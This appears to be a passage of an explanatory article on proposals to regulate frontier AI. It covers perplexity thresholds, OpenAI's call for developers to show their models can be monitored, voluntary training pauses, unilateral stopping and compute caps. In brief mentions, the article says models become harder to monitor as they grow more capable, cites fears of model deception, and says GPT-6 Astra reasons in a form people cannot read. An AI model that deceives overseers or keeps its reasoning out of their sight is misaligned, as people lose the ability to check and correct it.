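Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that always gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has published how its models have improved on it, although competitors could learn from the data.

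Perplexity has the advantage that developers can compute it before seeing what a model does in use. To compare companies, however, regulators would have to test every model on the same text, divided into comparable units, and make sure that nobody had trained on it. They would also miss improvements made after pretraining, because reasoning training and better tools can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The software setup that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, would have left its perplexity unchanged. A developer could therefore build a much stronger research agent without crossing a perplexity threshold.

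For the first threshold, OpenAI wants developers to show that people can monitor their models, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. That would address the deception that Axios' sources feared. OpenAI may find its own test hard to pass, because GPT-6 Astra, Parekh writes, reasons in a form that people can't read.

OpenAI complained that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. It said that pausing work on its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It also conceded that applying shared standards will always require some judgement. Lifland considers this need for judgement a serious weakness of rules that block a model until its developer has good enough safeguards, since researchers are still poor at assessing such risks. He prefers a cap on the computing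 power that companies may use for AI research. Regulators could measure computing power without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is.

### Slowing down or stopping

Häggström thinks Amodei's proposals miss the point. In September he had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 50. After reading the second essay, he said Amodei was offering to slow only to 85, when he ought to stop the car. He also objects that Anthropic recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt one unless its competitors do. He argues that someone on course to destroy the world has a duty to delay it unconditionally.

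The size of Anthropic's lead explains its reluctance. If it is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a single 90-day wait could erase most of that lead, whereas a 14-day wait would erase at most about a sixth. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was slowing down. Still, Anthropic has moved some way towards acting alone. In June it supported a pause only if several leading companies in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). Five months later it delayed a training run without any such agreement.

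In November, people debated more widely whether a company should go further and stop by itself, which supporters call SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander argued against the idea, while Mowshowitz, Häggström and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, argued for it. A company that stops loses its influence over how others build AI, but its unusually large sacrifice makes its warning to the public credible.

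Lifland calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction and thinks even the 14-day wait is useful practice. But he believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

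The disagreement depends largely on how hard it is to make superintelligent AI safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that Anthropic's approach looks achievable if the main requirement is a careful, competent organisation that cares about safety. If the problems go well beyond that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone. An extra two months would be valuable in the first case, when engineers already know what to fix, but might bring them no closer to a solution in the second. Mowshowitz also praised an OpenAI post against handing the future over to AI, but objected in *AI #197* that refusing a handover does not amount to a plan for avoiding one.

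Other critics worry about who would enforce the rules. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei said a great deal about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects large companies with many lawyers to shape the rules in their own favour. Lifland accepts that giving the government power to block models would cause huge problems, but thinks this is better than letting companies weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

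Patel's amendment has a practical advantage because anyone can check when a company released a model and whether people can still use it. Officials would have less discretion than if they had to judge whether each model was safe. But they would still need inspectors inside the company to find out whether its researchers had started using the model early, and those inspectors would need to see the same internal records that Anthropic would not let METR publish.
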